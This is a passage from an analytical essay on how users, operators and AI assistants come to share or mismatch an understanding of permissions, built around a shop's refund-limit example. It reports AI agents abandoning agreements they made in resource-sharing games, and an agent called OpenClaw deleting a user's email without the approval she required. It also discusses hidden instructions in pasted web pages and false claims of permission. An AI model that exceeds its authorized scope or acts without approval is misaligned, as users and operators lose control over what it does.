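The low overall rate has two weaknesses as evidence about permissions. GPT-5 worked from transcripts and both maps, so it could have recorded agreement where the follower chose the wrong landmark and nothing in the conversation revealed it. Li and colleagues warned of this kind of bias. Also, a wrong landmark soon causes trouble because the next direction doesn't fit the map, whereas a clerk can be wrong about his refund limit for months if every customer asks for less.

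Other tasks produce more failures. In *OneCommon*, two people see partly overlapping sets of dots and have to choose the same dot. Zhu and colleagues report that they fail in 56% of games, though this isn't directly comparable with 1.8%, which is a rate for single mentions. Failed conversations were longer and contained more hedging than successful ones, which suggests that talking more doesn't help unless someone asks about the right thing.

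Zhu and colleagues also tested whether AI models could detect these mismatches. GPT-5 scored 69 points lower when judging from both maps whether the partners meant the same landmark than when judging from the guide's map alone whether the guide's words were ambiguous. The scores are F1 on a 100-point scale, a measure that rewards finding real problems without raising false alarms. The comparison is not quite fair, because the ambiguity task mostly required the model to notice two landmarks with the same name on one map.

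A better test asked the models to interpret a phrase on each map separately, and flagged a problem if the interpretations differed. It flagged all 13 misunderstandings in the sample that the partners later repaired. When the models looked at both maps together, GPT-5 flagged 12 of the 13 and the smaller Gemma 4 flagged only 5.

### Asking people separately what they agreed

The same method works on people. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical lead who tells an engineer to "learn Torch" before debugging some code. The engineer agrees and spends a week on PyTorch, but the lead meant an older system called Lua-Torch. The transcript contains no objection or hesitation that could have revealed the misunderstanding.

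Liu and colleagues had AI models read the transcripts of 18 real working meetings, with 43 participants, and write multiple-choice questions about what the participants had agreed. Each person answered alone. When two people gave different answers, the participants judged whether this was a genuine disagreement that they had not already discussed.

A small model the researchers trained for this task found an average of 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting. Together, the three models in the study found 87 distinct disagreements, or nearly five per meeting. The true number could be higher, because the models' questions may not have covered everything people disagreed about.

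It could also be lower, because a multiple-choice question may lead people to form opinions about something they had never considered, and their different answers then look like a disagreement that existed before the question. This matters for permissions because two clerks may disagree about an unusual refund without having misunderstood their manager. She may never have decided the matter, as with sketching in the library.

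Still, these results are more relevant to authorization than the MapTask results are. The disagreements in the researchers' artificial test conversations included ones about the scope of a plan, its procedure and the standard for success. Only 24% were about the meaning of a shared term, as in the Torch example. People disagree about permissions in much the same ways, though the study did not separate permissions from other things people might agree on.

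The artificial conversations also show why such disagreements are hard to spot from a transcript. The best existing model tested, GPT-5.4, scored 32 out of 100 on F1 when asked to list the hidden disagreements. It scored 50 when it wrote questions for simulated participants to answer, and 82 when it could also see each participant's private goals and assumptions. A better reader of transcripts would still lack most of that private information, but the participants can supply it if asked.

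Asking specific questions can improve results as well as reveal problems. Liu and colleagues tested teams of AI agents on HiddenBench, a set of tasks in which each agent has information that the others need. The teams solved 24.6% of the tasks after ordinary discussion and 26.2% after a prompt to reconsider whether they disagreed. They solved 35.4% when the trained model asked them specific questions and they discussed their different answers.

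### Agents that agree and then do something else

People and AI agents who find a mismatch may still fail to act on what they have agreed. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) ran 720 games in which two AI agents shared a supply of resources such as wood and stone. Each agent needed a particular mix for its own projects. The agents exchanged up to five messages each and then chose how much to take. If together they took more than the supply, neither scored anything.

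In the most competitive games, exchanging messages raised the agents' joint score from 18% to 63% of the best possible score. But the agents still overdrew the supply in 15.7% of all rounds. An AI judge concluded that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 42% of those overdrawn rounds. Sometimes one agent proposed a division, the other accepted it, and the first then worked out a new division as if it had never made the proposal.

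Yao and colleagues then showed one pair of models, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, complete descriptions of each other's projects. The judge found mistaken ideas about the other agent in 1% of rounds, down from 37.5%, but its findings of abandoned agreements barely changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%. The judge agreed only moderately with human readers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast is large.

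The games concern commitments rather than permissions, since neither agent had any authority over the other, so they bear on permissions indirectly. An agent may know its limit, state it correctly and still exceed it, and grounding will not fix that. The agents also knew immediately after an overdraw that something had gone wrong, an advantage that a shop may lack. Of the rounds following an overdraw, 83% produced a score.

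### Tenerife: two clearances and an "OK"

On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s collided at Los Rodeos airport in Tenerife, killing 583 people. A KLM plane had started its take-off while a Pan Am plane was still taxiing on the same runway. Low cloud hid the planes from each other and from the control tower.

A departing crew needed two permissions. The *air traffic control clearance* set the route they would fly after take-off, and the *take-off clearance* allowed them to start down the runway. The KLM crew had neither when the captain first began to open the throttles. His first officer objected that they had no air traffic control clearance, and the captain told him to ask for it.

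The first officer radioed that they were ready for take-off and waiting for their air traffic control clearance. The controller answered only the second part. He said they were "cleared" to a radio beacon and gave a height, a heading and a right turn "after take-off", but he did not clear them to take off. The first officer repeated the route correctly and added a few words of his own. Before he had finished, the captain started the take-off.

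| Words on the radio | What the speaker meant | How the other side took them |
|---|---|---|
| Controller: "cleared" to the beacon | This is your route once you are in the air | The captain acted as if they could go |
| First officer: "We are now at take-off" | Apparently, that they were taking off | The plane was in position and waiting |
| Controller: "OK" | Apparently, that he had heard | Nothing was wrong with taking off |

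The controller's "OK" came through clearly in the KLM cockpit. After a short pause, he told the crew to stand by for take-off and wait for his call. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew, alarmed by what they had heard, radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and a shrill noise in the KLM cockpit covered much of both.

The KLM crew had one more chance to catch the misunderstanding. The controller asked the Pan Am crew to report when they had left the runway, and they said they would. The KLM flight engineer heard this and asked whether the Pan Am plane was still on the runway. The captain answered emphatically that it was not, and continued the takeoff.

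The Spanish investigators concluded that the fundamental cause was that the captain took off without clearance and then did not stop when he had reason to. In their comments on the report, the Dutch authorities put more weight on the misunderstanding between the crew and the tower, and held that the crew were convinced they had clearance. These accounts don't conflict about permission. Nobody had cleared the crew for take-off, and their mistaken belief affects only how much we should blame them.

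The "OK" itself probably did not give permission. The controller thought the plane was standing still, and it was already moving when he answered.

Tenerife resembles the MapTask's duplicated landmarks because one word, "cleared", covered two different permissions. The first officer's readback did not expose the difference because it accurately repeated the route, which both sides agreed on. "We are now at take-off" might have exposed it, but the phrase fitted both sides' ideas of what was happening.

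### How the radio rules changed

The Spanish report recommended that crews follow clearances exactly, that everyone use standard, unambiguous language, and that controllers avoid the word "take-off" in route clearances. Under current international procedures, controllers say "take-off" only when they clear a plane to take off or cancel that clearance. At other times, they and the pilots say "departure". A crew that hears "take-off" from the tower therefore knows which clearance the controller means.

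Pilots must also read back route clearances and any clearance to enter, cross, land on or take off from a runway; an "OK" or "roger" is not enough. The controller has to listen to the readback and correct any mistake.

Readbacks are usually accurate. In the 1990s, Kim Cardosi and colleagues analysed recordings of American controllers and pilots for the Federal Aviation Administration, and found readback errors in fewer than 1% of the controllers' messages. But busy controllers send many messages, and the controllers did not catch every error. These figures also measure only whether pilots repeat the right words, so the first officer's readback of the route at Tenerife would count as accurate.

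### Why no number of confirmations is enough

The *coordinated attack problem*, which the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978 as a paradox about two generals, shows that adding confirmations never produces certainty when any of them may go astray. Two allied generals are camped on opposite hills. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

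General A sends the message "Attack at dawn". Call the plan p, and write K for "knows".

- When the message arrives, B knows the plan: K_B p.
- A does not know that it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. When that arrives, K_A K_B p.
- B does not know that his confirmation arrived, so A confirms the confirmation. When that arrives, K_B K_A K_B p.

Each delivered message adds one layer of knowledge. *Common knowledge* requires infinitely many layers, like the layers of belief in Stalnaker's definition of common ground. However many messages arrive, the sender of the last one does not know whether it got through.

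No plan can guarantee that the generals attack together or not at all, unless it has them attack even if they receive no messages, or never attack.

1. Take a case in which both attack after as few deliveries as possible.
2. Whoever sent the last message to arrive cannot tell whether it arrived, so he would attack even if the enemy had captured the messenger.
3. The plan guarantees that neither attacks alone, so the other general would then attack too.
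4. They would therefore both attack after one delivery fewer, which contradicts the first step.

The generals can coordinate only by attacking when no message has arrived at all. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses later proved more generally that this kind of coordination requires common knowledge, which messages over an unreliable channel cannot create. In *Grounding in Conversation*, Kruijff-Korbayová (2005) concludes that in practice people have to act on their own assumptions about what they share.

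People in the same room can avoid the problem. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes Lewis's alternative to endless layers. If two people agree aloud to meet at a museum at noon, each knows that they agreed, and each can tell from the agreement that the other knows this too and that they expect to meet. This is a finite basis for common knowledge. Radio messages and emails do not supply one so easily, because the sender cannot see that the other person has received them.

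### Why one specific readback still helps

A readback can make a mistake much less likely, though it cannot rule one out. Take the shop that wrote on a Wednesday that its assistant's limit would rise to $150 "next Friday". Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant has the wrong Friday in mind. It would reply "Understood" either way, so the shop should still put the chance of a mistake at 10%.

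Now suppose the assistant replies, "From Friday the 14th, I can refund up to $150", and the 14th is the date the shop meant. If the assistant had the right date in mind, it would write that date 99% of the time, say. If it had the wrong date in mind, it would write the right one only by a slip, perhaps 1% of the time. The chance that it has misunderstood is now

(0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.001

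or about one in 900. The figures are invented, but the reason for the improvement is general. A reply is useful to the extent that a person who had misunderstood would have replied differently. Repeating "next Friday" word for word would have been almost as useless as "Understood", and so would repeating "learn Torch". It is better to restate a permission in different words, or to say what one is about to do.

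Permissions are also easier than the generals' problem because usually only one party has to act. If the shop's approval of a $120 refund reaches the assistant, the assistant can pay even though the shop doesn't yet know that its message arrived. If the message gets lost, the customer has to wait. So if the assistant never acts without clear permission, most lost messages only cause delays. The KLM crew would have been safe if they had followed the same rule.

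Withdrawing a permission is different because, if the message is lost, the recipient may keep acting on a permission the sender thinks has ended. A shop that lowers its refund limit from $200 to $50 should not assume the assistant knows about the change until the assistant states the new limit. If the assistant doesn't reply, the shop can resend the message or switch off refunds until it does.

The customer who wrote "You're allowed to do this" has shown that she is mistaken about the refund limit. If the assistant replies "OK, let me look into that," she could think it agrees with her. "I can refund $50 of the $120. Where did you see a higher limit?" would be harder to misread. If she mentions the forum post, the assistant can tell the shop, which may want to publish its real limit before other customers read the post.

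## When an AI system's user and its operator disagree about what is allowed

In the refund chat, only the assistant has both the customer's message and the shop's instructions, so it has to deal with the mismatch. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for their models that cover much of this situation. Under both companies' rules, the customer cannot raise the limit by saying it is higher. The rules are less helpful on how the assistant could check whether she is right.

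### Who can see what

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It treats a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled by source. *System* messages come from OpenAI, *developer* messages come from the operator, and *user* messages come from the person using the product. The model's own replies are *assistant* messages, and *tool* messages contain the results of programs the model runs, such as a web search.

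OpenAI has revised the document since then, including on October 29, 2026. In the newsletter post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with an earlier one and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. The 2025 text is therefore probably still a good guide to that ranking.

If the shop had built its assistant on an OpenAI model, the parties would see roughly the following:

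| | The shop | The customer | The assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published rules | Can read them | Can read them | Has been trained on them |
| OpenAI's system messages | May not know they exist | May not know they exist | Receives them |
| The shop's instructions | Wrote them | Usually cannot see them | Receives them |
| The chat | Can keep a copy | Sees it | Receives it, but may lose the older parts |
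| The assistant's private reasoning | May see a summary at most | May see a summary at most | Writes it |

To find the mismatch, somebody has to compare what the customer believes with what the shop wrote. The customer could read all of OpenAI's published rules and not find the $50 limit. Even if the shop read every chat, it might not learn that its customers believe in a $200 limit, because a customer who asks for $45 doesn't reveal that belief. The first sign is the customer's message about the $120, which the shop may not look at until the chat is over.

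The assistant has a better view than the user or the operator, but it cannot be sure of everything it sees. OpenAI notes that a model cannot know whether there is a user separate from the operator. The operator can also send the model "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. So a chat history that shows the assistant promising a $200 refund does not prove that it made the promise.

Customers also bring different assumptions to a chatbot. In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025) had 32 Hungarian speakers talk to a chatbot in English on three consecutive days. The participants differed in what common ground they expected to have with it, and tended to approach it as if it were human. Over the three days they changed how they opened and closed the conversations, how direct they were, and how they repaired misunderstandings.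 These were open-ended chats that did not involve permissions, but a shop's customer is probably like a participant on the first day. She may assume that the assistant can ring the manager, as a clerk could, or that it has read the same forum she has.

### Whose instruction wins

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, from highest to lowest:

1. *Root*: rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override.
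2. *System*: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary, for example for younger users.
3. *Developer*: the operator's instructions.
4. *User*: the user's instructions.
5. *Guideline*: defaults that context alone can override, such as a rule against swearing when a user asks for a realistic pirate.

Quoted text, tool results and the model's own earlier messages have no authority unless someone with authority grants it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports the same division of labour in the new version, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* likewise names Anthropic, operators and users as Claude's three "principals".

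This is close to Lewis's definition of the score by rules. What the assistant may do depends on who said what and in which order, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. If the shop writes "$200" in January and "$50" in February, the limit is $50. Lewis set aside the case of a Slave with two Masters, and the ranking handles one version of it. The ranking doesn't help when two co-owners both write developer messages, except by favouring whoever wrote last.

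The customer's claim fails for several reasons in this system. Her message ranks below the shop's. If she pasted in the forum post, it would be quoted text, which has no authority. If the assistant had told her last week that the limit was $200, that statement would have no authority either.

OpenAI departs from Lewis in how it treats an authority's mistakes. When Lewis's Master "reminds" the Slave of a holiday he never granted, the Slave gets the holiday. An OpenAI model should set aside an instruction that it suspects is mistaken. OpenAI's rule works better when a shop has confused two branches' limits, but it also lets the assistant ignore some orders it merely finds odd. OpenAI limits this by asking the model to check before it does anything with serious consequences, though a shop that wrote its instructions months ago may not be available to answer.

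The ranking also takes account of what an operator evidently wants. In one of OpenAI's examples, the operator has written only that the model is an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for the latest sports news. Nobody has forbidden sports news, so it has weak permission in von Wright's sense. OpenAI still wants the model to decline and offer cooking tips, because the request goes against the spirit of the instruction. If this were the rule in the library, a reader could not assume that sketching was allowed just because no rule mentioned it, but would have to ask what the library was for. (Sketching would probably pass.)

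The example closest to the refund case is about free shipping. The operator tells the model that it is "not authorized to provide free shipping" and quotes the user's communication preferences, to be used only for style. The preferences ask the model to thank the user for shopping at Acme and to give the user any shipping discount they ask for. When the user asks for free shipping, the model should decline, because the user can decide how the model talks to them but not what the shop charges. The model should then thank them for shopping at Acme, and OpenAI counts a reply that leaves out the thanks as a mistake too.

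### What to do with a claim that the assistant cannot check

An assistant can use a ranking to choose between two instructions, but the customer is both giving an instruction and reporting that somebody has already given permission. If that were true, the assistant would have no conflict to resolve.

OpenAI deals with such reports mainly by limiting their influence. A model should not let orders, moral appeals or clever arguments in lower-ranking messages change how it interprets higher-ranking principles. A lower-ranking message that says "You're allowed to do this" therefore gives the model no reason to read "up to $50" as "up to $200".

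OpenAI also covers instructions whose source is unclear, as when a user pastes in a web page without noticing the instructions hidden in it. The model should then ask the user to confirm before doing anything that could cause harm. This works because the user has the authority to decide and just hasn't noticed what they pasted. It doesn't work for the refund, because the customer sincerely believes the refund is allowed. Her confirmation would add no new information, so the assistant needs to ask the shop.

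Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which the company calls the final authority on its vision for Claude, discusses a more closely related case, in which an approval reaches Claude through another AI agent. If that agent lacks the authority to give the approval itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved. Claude should also check important approvals against its other information, especially if the action would be hard to undo.

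This instruction applies von Wright's distinction between giving permission and reporting it. Anthropic wrote it for AI agents that work together, but the reasoning also applies to a customer. The assistant can treat her message as evidence that the shop has raised its limit, but the evidence is weak because she gives no source and the written instructions contradict it. If she had sent a message from the shop with an order number and a manager's name, the evidence would be stronger and the assistant would have something to check.

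OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec has new rules about evidence of what people want. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the changes, a model should keep what a user has said apart from what it has inferred. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. This resembles Brandom's scorekeeping, in which a listener keeps one list of what a speaker would admit to and another of what follows from her words. But Brandom's scorekeeper holds people to both lists, whereas OpenAI wants the model to treat the second as provisional.

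Mowshowitz quotes a related passage, according to which a model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI applies the same approach to operators. Suppose the assistant has seen the shop approve nineteen out of twenty refund requests for more than $50. It may be right to expect a yes this time, but the shop hasn't said yes. Even someone who thinks that consent is only a state of mind should agree that the shop hasn't consented, because it has not yet formed any attitude to this refund.

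OpenAI also wants its models to do more than follow instructions literally. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. These aims can conflict. An assistant with good judgment might predict that refusing a loyal customer over $70 would be bad for the shop, and could well be right. Under the rule against treating predictions as decisions, it may tell the shop this but may not make the payment.

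### An agreed scope

OpenAI's rule for longer tasks looks much more like Stalnaker's theory. A model that acts on its own, such as one booking a trip, needs a "mutually understood scope of autonomy" with the user. The scope covers which goals the model may pursue, what it may spend, and when it must stop and ask.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, with everything booked through a saved travel account, but doesn't mention a budget. Before booking, the model lists what it plans to do, including a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and asks whether that is right. A specific readback like this would have shown which Friday the shop meant. It also raises a question the user may not have considered, so the answer can create a new permission as well as reveal an existing one.

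The scope is common ground between only two of the three parties. If the customer and the assistant agreed on a $120 refund, they would have a mutually understood scope that the shop had no part in. OpenAI avoids this by making every scope subject to the ranking of instructions. A user's permission therefore counts only if the ranking allows the user to give it, and common ground determines how far that permission extends.

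### Claims that loosen and claims that tighten

Anthropic asks Claude to examine requests that unlock behaviour more carefully than requests to be more cautious. If the customer had written "You aren't allowed to refund me without asking which card I want", the assistant could ask her which card without checking whether the shop has such a rule.

The assistant treats the two claims differently because of what happens if each is false. Wrongly believing that a limit is higher would lead it to give away the shop's money, while wrongly believing that it has to ask about a card would only waste a few seconds. On Lewis's account, the customer can't move the boundary in either direction, and Anthropic's rule doesn't give her that power. The assistant acts as if she were right about the card only because doing so is less risky.

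Whether a claim loosens or tightens the assistant's limits is only a rough guide to the harm it can do, though. Suppose a customer falsely writes that the shop has stopped all refunds until Monday, and the assistant believes her and turns everyone else away. Her claim tightens the limits, but many people go without refunds they should have had. A customer can ask the assistant to do less for her, but she has no authority to restrict what it does for others. A claim that the shop lets its assistant use first names, on the other hand, loosens a limit but hardly matters.

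OpenAI relies more on how much harm a mistake would do. In an example from the new version that KIberblick describes, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks first if the bank details on a bill have changed. The user's general permission to pay bills hasn't changed, but it probably didn't cover paying a stranger, and a wrong transfer is hard to reverse.

Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples, several reasons support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That seems fair for this example, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. It would be harder to decide whether the agent should pay a bill from the usual plumber that is 15% higher than last time. Nothing about the bill suggests fraud, and asking about every such bill would defeat the purpose of automatic payment.

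He also reports that OpenAI has moved its rule about controlling side effects, which include spending money, from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. This is reasonable when a user tells a model to delete their own files without asking. It is less reasonable when a customer tells the shop's assistant not to worry about the cost, because the shop pays. The $50 limit prevents that in the refund case. If the shop had set no limit, the assistant would have to go by what the shop evidently wanted.

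### What the assistant may say about its instructions

A shop may have good reasons to keep its instructions private. If customers knew that the assistant could refund up to $50 without approval, more of them might ask for $50. Anthropic therefore lets Claude decline to reveal an operator's instructions, as long as Claude does not lie.

Anthropic also gives users some protections that operators cannot remove. For example, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. OpenAI similarly wants a model to say so explicitly when it cannot carry out an instruction, with exceptions to protect privileged information. In the free shipping example, the model says that it can't offer free shipping and gives no reason.

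These rules separate the refusal from the reason for it. In Stalnaker's terms, it becomes common ground between the customer and the assistant that she will not get $120 in this chat, while the instruction behind the refusal stays private. She can then act on the refusal. If the assistant instead said that it was "looking into it" and never returned to the subject, it would also keep the instruction private, but she might wait for weeks.

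Brandom's model seemed to put the assistant at a disadvantage because it has an excellent reason that it cannot give. The rules partly solve this by letting the assistant refer the customer to the shop, which can both explain the limit and change it. The assistant then doesn't have to win an argument with her about the limit. This is a deferral in Brandom's sense, and it is better than the customer's deferral to the stranger on the forum because the shop can answer both "How do you know?" and "What gives you the right?"

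The shop should not expect the figure itself to stay secret for long. Customers can learn something about the limit from every refund the assistant grants or refuses, and they talk to each other. If the stranger's post was an honest guess based on what a few customers had reported, publishing the real limit might have been less trouble for the shop than hiding it.

### How well models follow these rules

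Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and KIberblick points out that OpenAI admits something similar about its own models.

OpenAI has measured how often its models comply with the Model Spec as a whole:

| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
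| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Models from GPT-5 onwards did better than earlier ones. GPT-5.3 Instant scored two points higher than GPT-5 Instant, but GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points lower than GPT-5 Thinking.

The tests cover everything in the Spec, including tone and personality, so the results don't show that GPT-5.4 Thinking accepts a false claim of permission 13% of the time. A model could lose most of its points for being long-winded without ever exceeding a refund limit. It could also score well overall and still be easily fooled about permissions.

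A test for the refund case would have to separate the effect of the claim from the effect of the limit. One could send the same request for $120 in four versions, with the limit at $50 or $200, and with or without the words "You're allowed to do this". A model that follows the ranking would pay only under the $200 limit, with or without the extra words. If a model paid more often under the $50 limit when the words were there, the increase would measure how far it treats a claim of permission as permission. The $200 versions are needed because a model that refused every refund would pass every $50 version despite being useless to the shop.

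### When the assistant loses an instruction

In the cases so far, the assistant has had access to the right limit, but in a long conversation it may lose that access. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know that this has happened or which parts the model still has access to.

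In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how an AI agent called OpenClaw had begun deleting her email without her approval. She had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software lost her instruction to wait when it condensed the agent's history to make room. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

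Yue's restriction was still on her scoreboard but no longer on the agent's. Nobody in this case had claimed a permission that didn't exist. If the score were only what all the scoreboards agree on, the restriction would have stopped being part of the score when the software dropped it, which is plainly wrong. The public-record view gives the right result, that the restriction is still part of the score, because Yue gave the instruction and never withdrew it. The uptake theories can give the same result, because the agent understood the instruction when she gave it.

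Yue also could not have foreseen the mismatch. She could scroll up and read her own instruction, which would have reassured her. A user in this position can have a more complete record than the agent and assume the agent has the same one.

The remedy is to keep permissions outside the conversation. OpenAI recommends recording a scope of autonomy in a structured form, with separate entries for limits such as which tools the model may use, how much it may spend and when it must stop. The platform can then enforce these limits without relying on the model's memory. Every scope should also expire after a set time, so that forgotten permissions don't last forever, and any other agents the model brings in must work under the same scope.

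For the shop, the simplest version is a payment system that rejects any refund above $50. This would prevent an overpayment whether the assistant had lost its instructions, believed the customer, or knew the limit and ignored it, as some agents ignored their own agreements in Yao and colleagues' resource games. But an assistant that had lost its instructions could still tell the customer that $120 was fine, leaving her with a worse misunderstanding than before.

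### Three replies to the customer

The assistant could pay the $120, refuse without explanation, or point out the mismatch and offer a way to resolve it. In the original case the customer is wrong, but the assistant has to choose without being certain of that. Suppose that in another version the shop raised the limit to $200 this morning, but the assistant never received the message.

| Reply | If she is right (the limit is now $200) | If she is wrong (the limit is $50) |
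|---|---|---|
| Pay $120 | She gets what the shop allows | The shop pays $70 more than it allowed |
| Refuse without explanation | She goes without $120 that the shop would have paid | She goes without $50 that the shop would have paid, and still believes in the $200 limit |
| Name the mismatch, refund $50 and ask the shop about the rest | She gets $50 now and $70 later | She gets $50 and learns that the rest needs approval; the shop spends time on a query |

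Since Claude usually cannot verify who it is talking to, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and ask which way of responding would be best for the whole group. Say 1,000 customers claim that a $120 refund is allowed, 100 of them are right, and each query costs the shop $5 in staff time.

- Paying everyone costs the shop 900 × $70 = $63,000 more than it allowed.
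- Refusing everyone deprives customers of 100 × $120 + 900 × $50 = $57,000 that the shop was willing to pay.
- Naming the mismatch and passing on every request costs 1,000 × $5 = $5,000, and 100 customers wait for $70 each.

The figures are invented, but the third reply remains the best option unless the customers are very reliable. If a proportion q of them are right, paying costs an average of $70 × (1 − q) per customer, which is less than $5 only if q is above about 93%. Even then, the shop should decide whether to take that risk, since it is the shop's money. It could accept the risk by telling the assistant to accept such claims or by raising the limit.

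The sums also show why a shop might prefer the second reply. Customers bear the $57,000 cost, so a shop that looks only at its own accounts will see a saving, though it may not last. Dombi and colleagues cite a study of a banking chatbot whose users tried many ways around a breakdown and gave up only after repeated failures. They also cite research on a medical appointment chatbot whose users most often rephrased their messages, which worked least well. A customer who hears only "Sorry, I can't help with that" doesn't know whether the assistant has misunderstood her, so she may well write the same request five times, giving the assistant another chance to get it wrong each time.

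The third reply also has a drawback that isn't counted in the sums. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm too many trivial actions get into the habit of confirming everything. A manager with 1,000 queries might start approving them without reading them, which would make the check worthless. The assistant can reduce the number of queries by asking each customer where she saw the higher limit. If she names a forum, it can explain that the shop didn't write the post and let her decide whether to take the matter further. If she names the shop's help page, it can look at the page. It then needs to ask the manager only about claims that might be true, such as one about a phone call with the shop's staff.

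If the shop says yes, the assistant may pay this customer the other $70, but it should not conclude that the limit is now $120. The new Model Spec has a similar rule for users. According to KIberblick's summary, a request made in one situation is not a standing preference unless the user says it is. The next customer who wants $120 will need a separate approval unless the shop tells the assistant that it has changed the limit for everyone.
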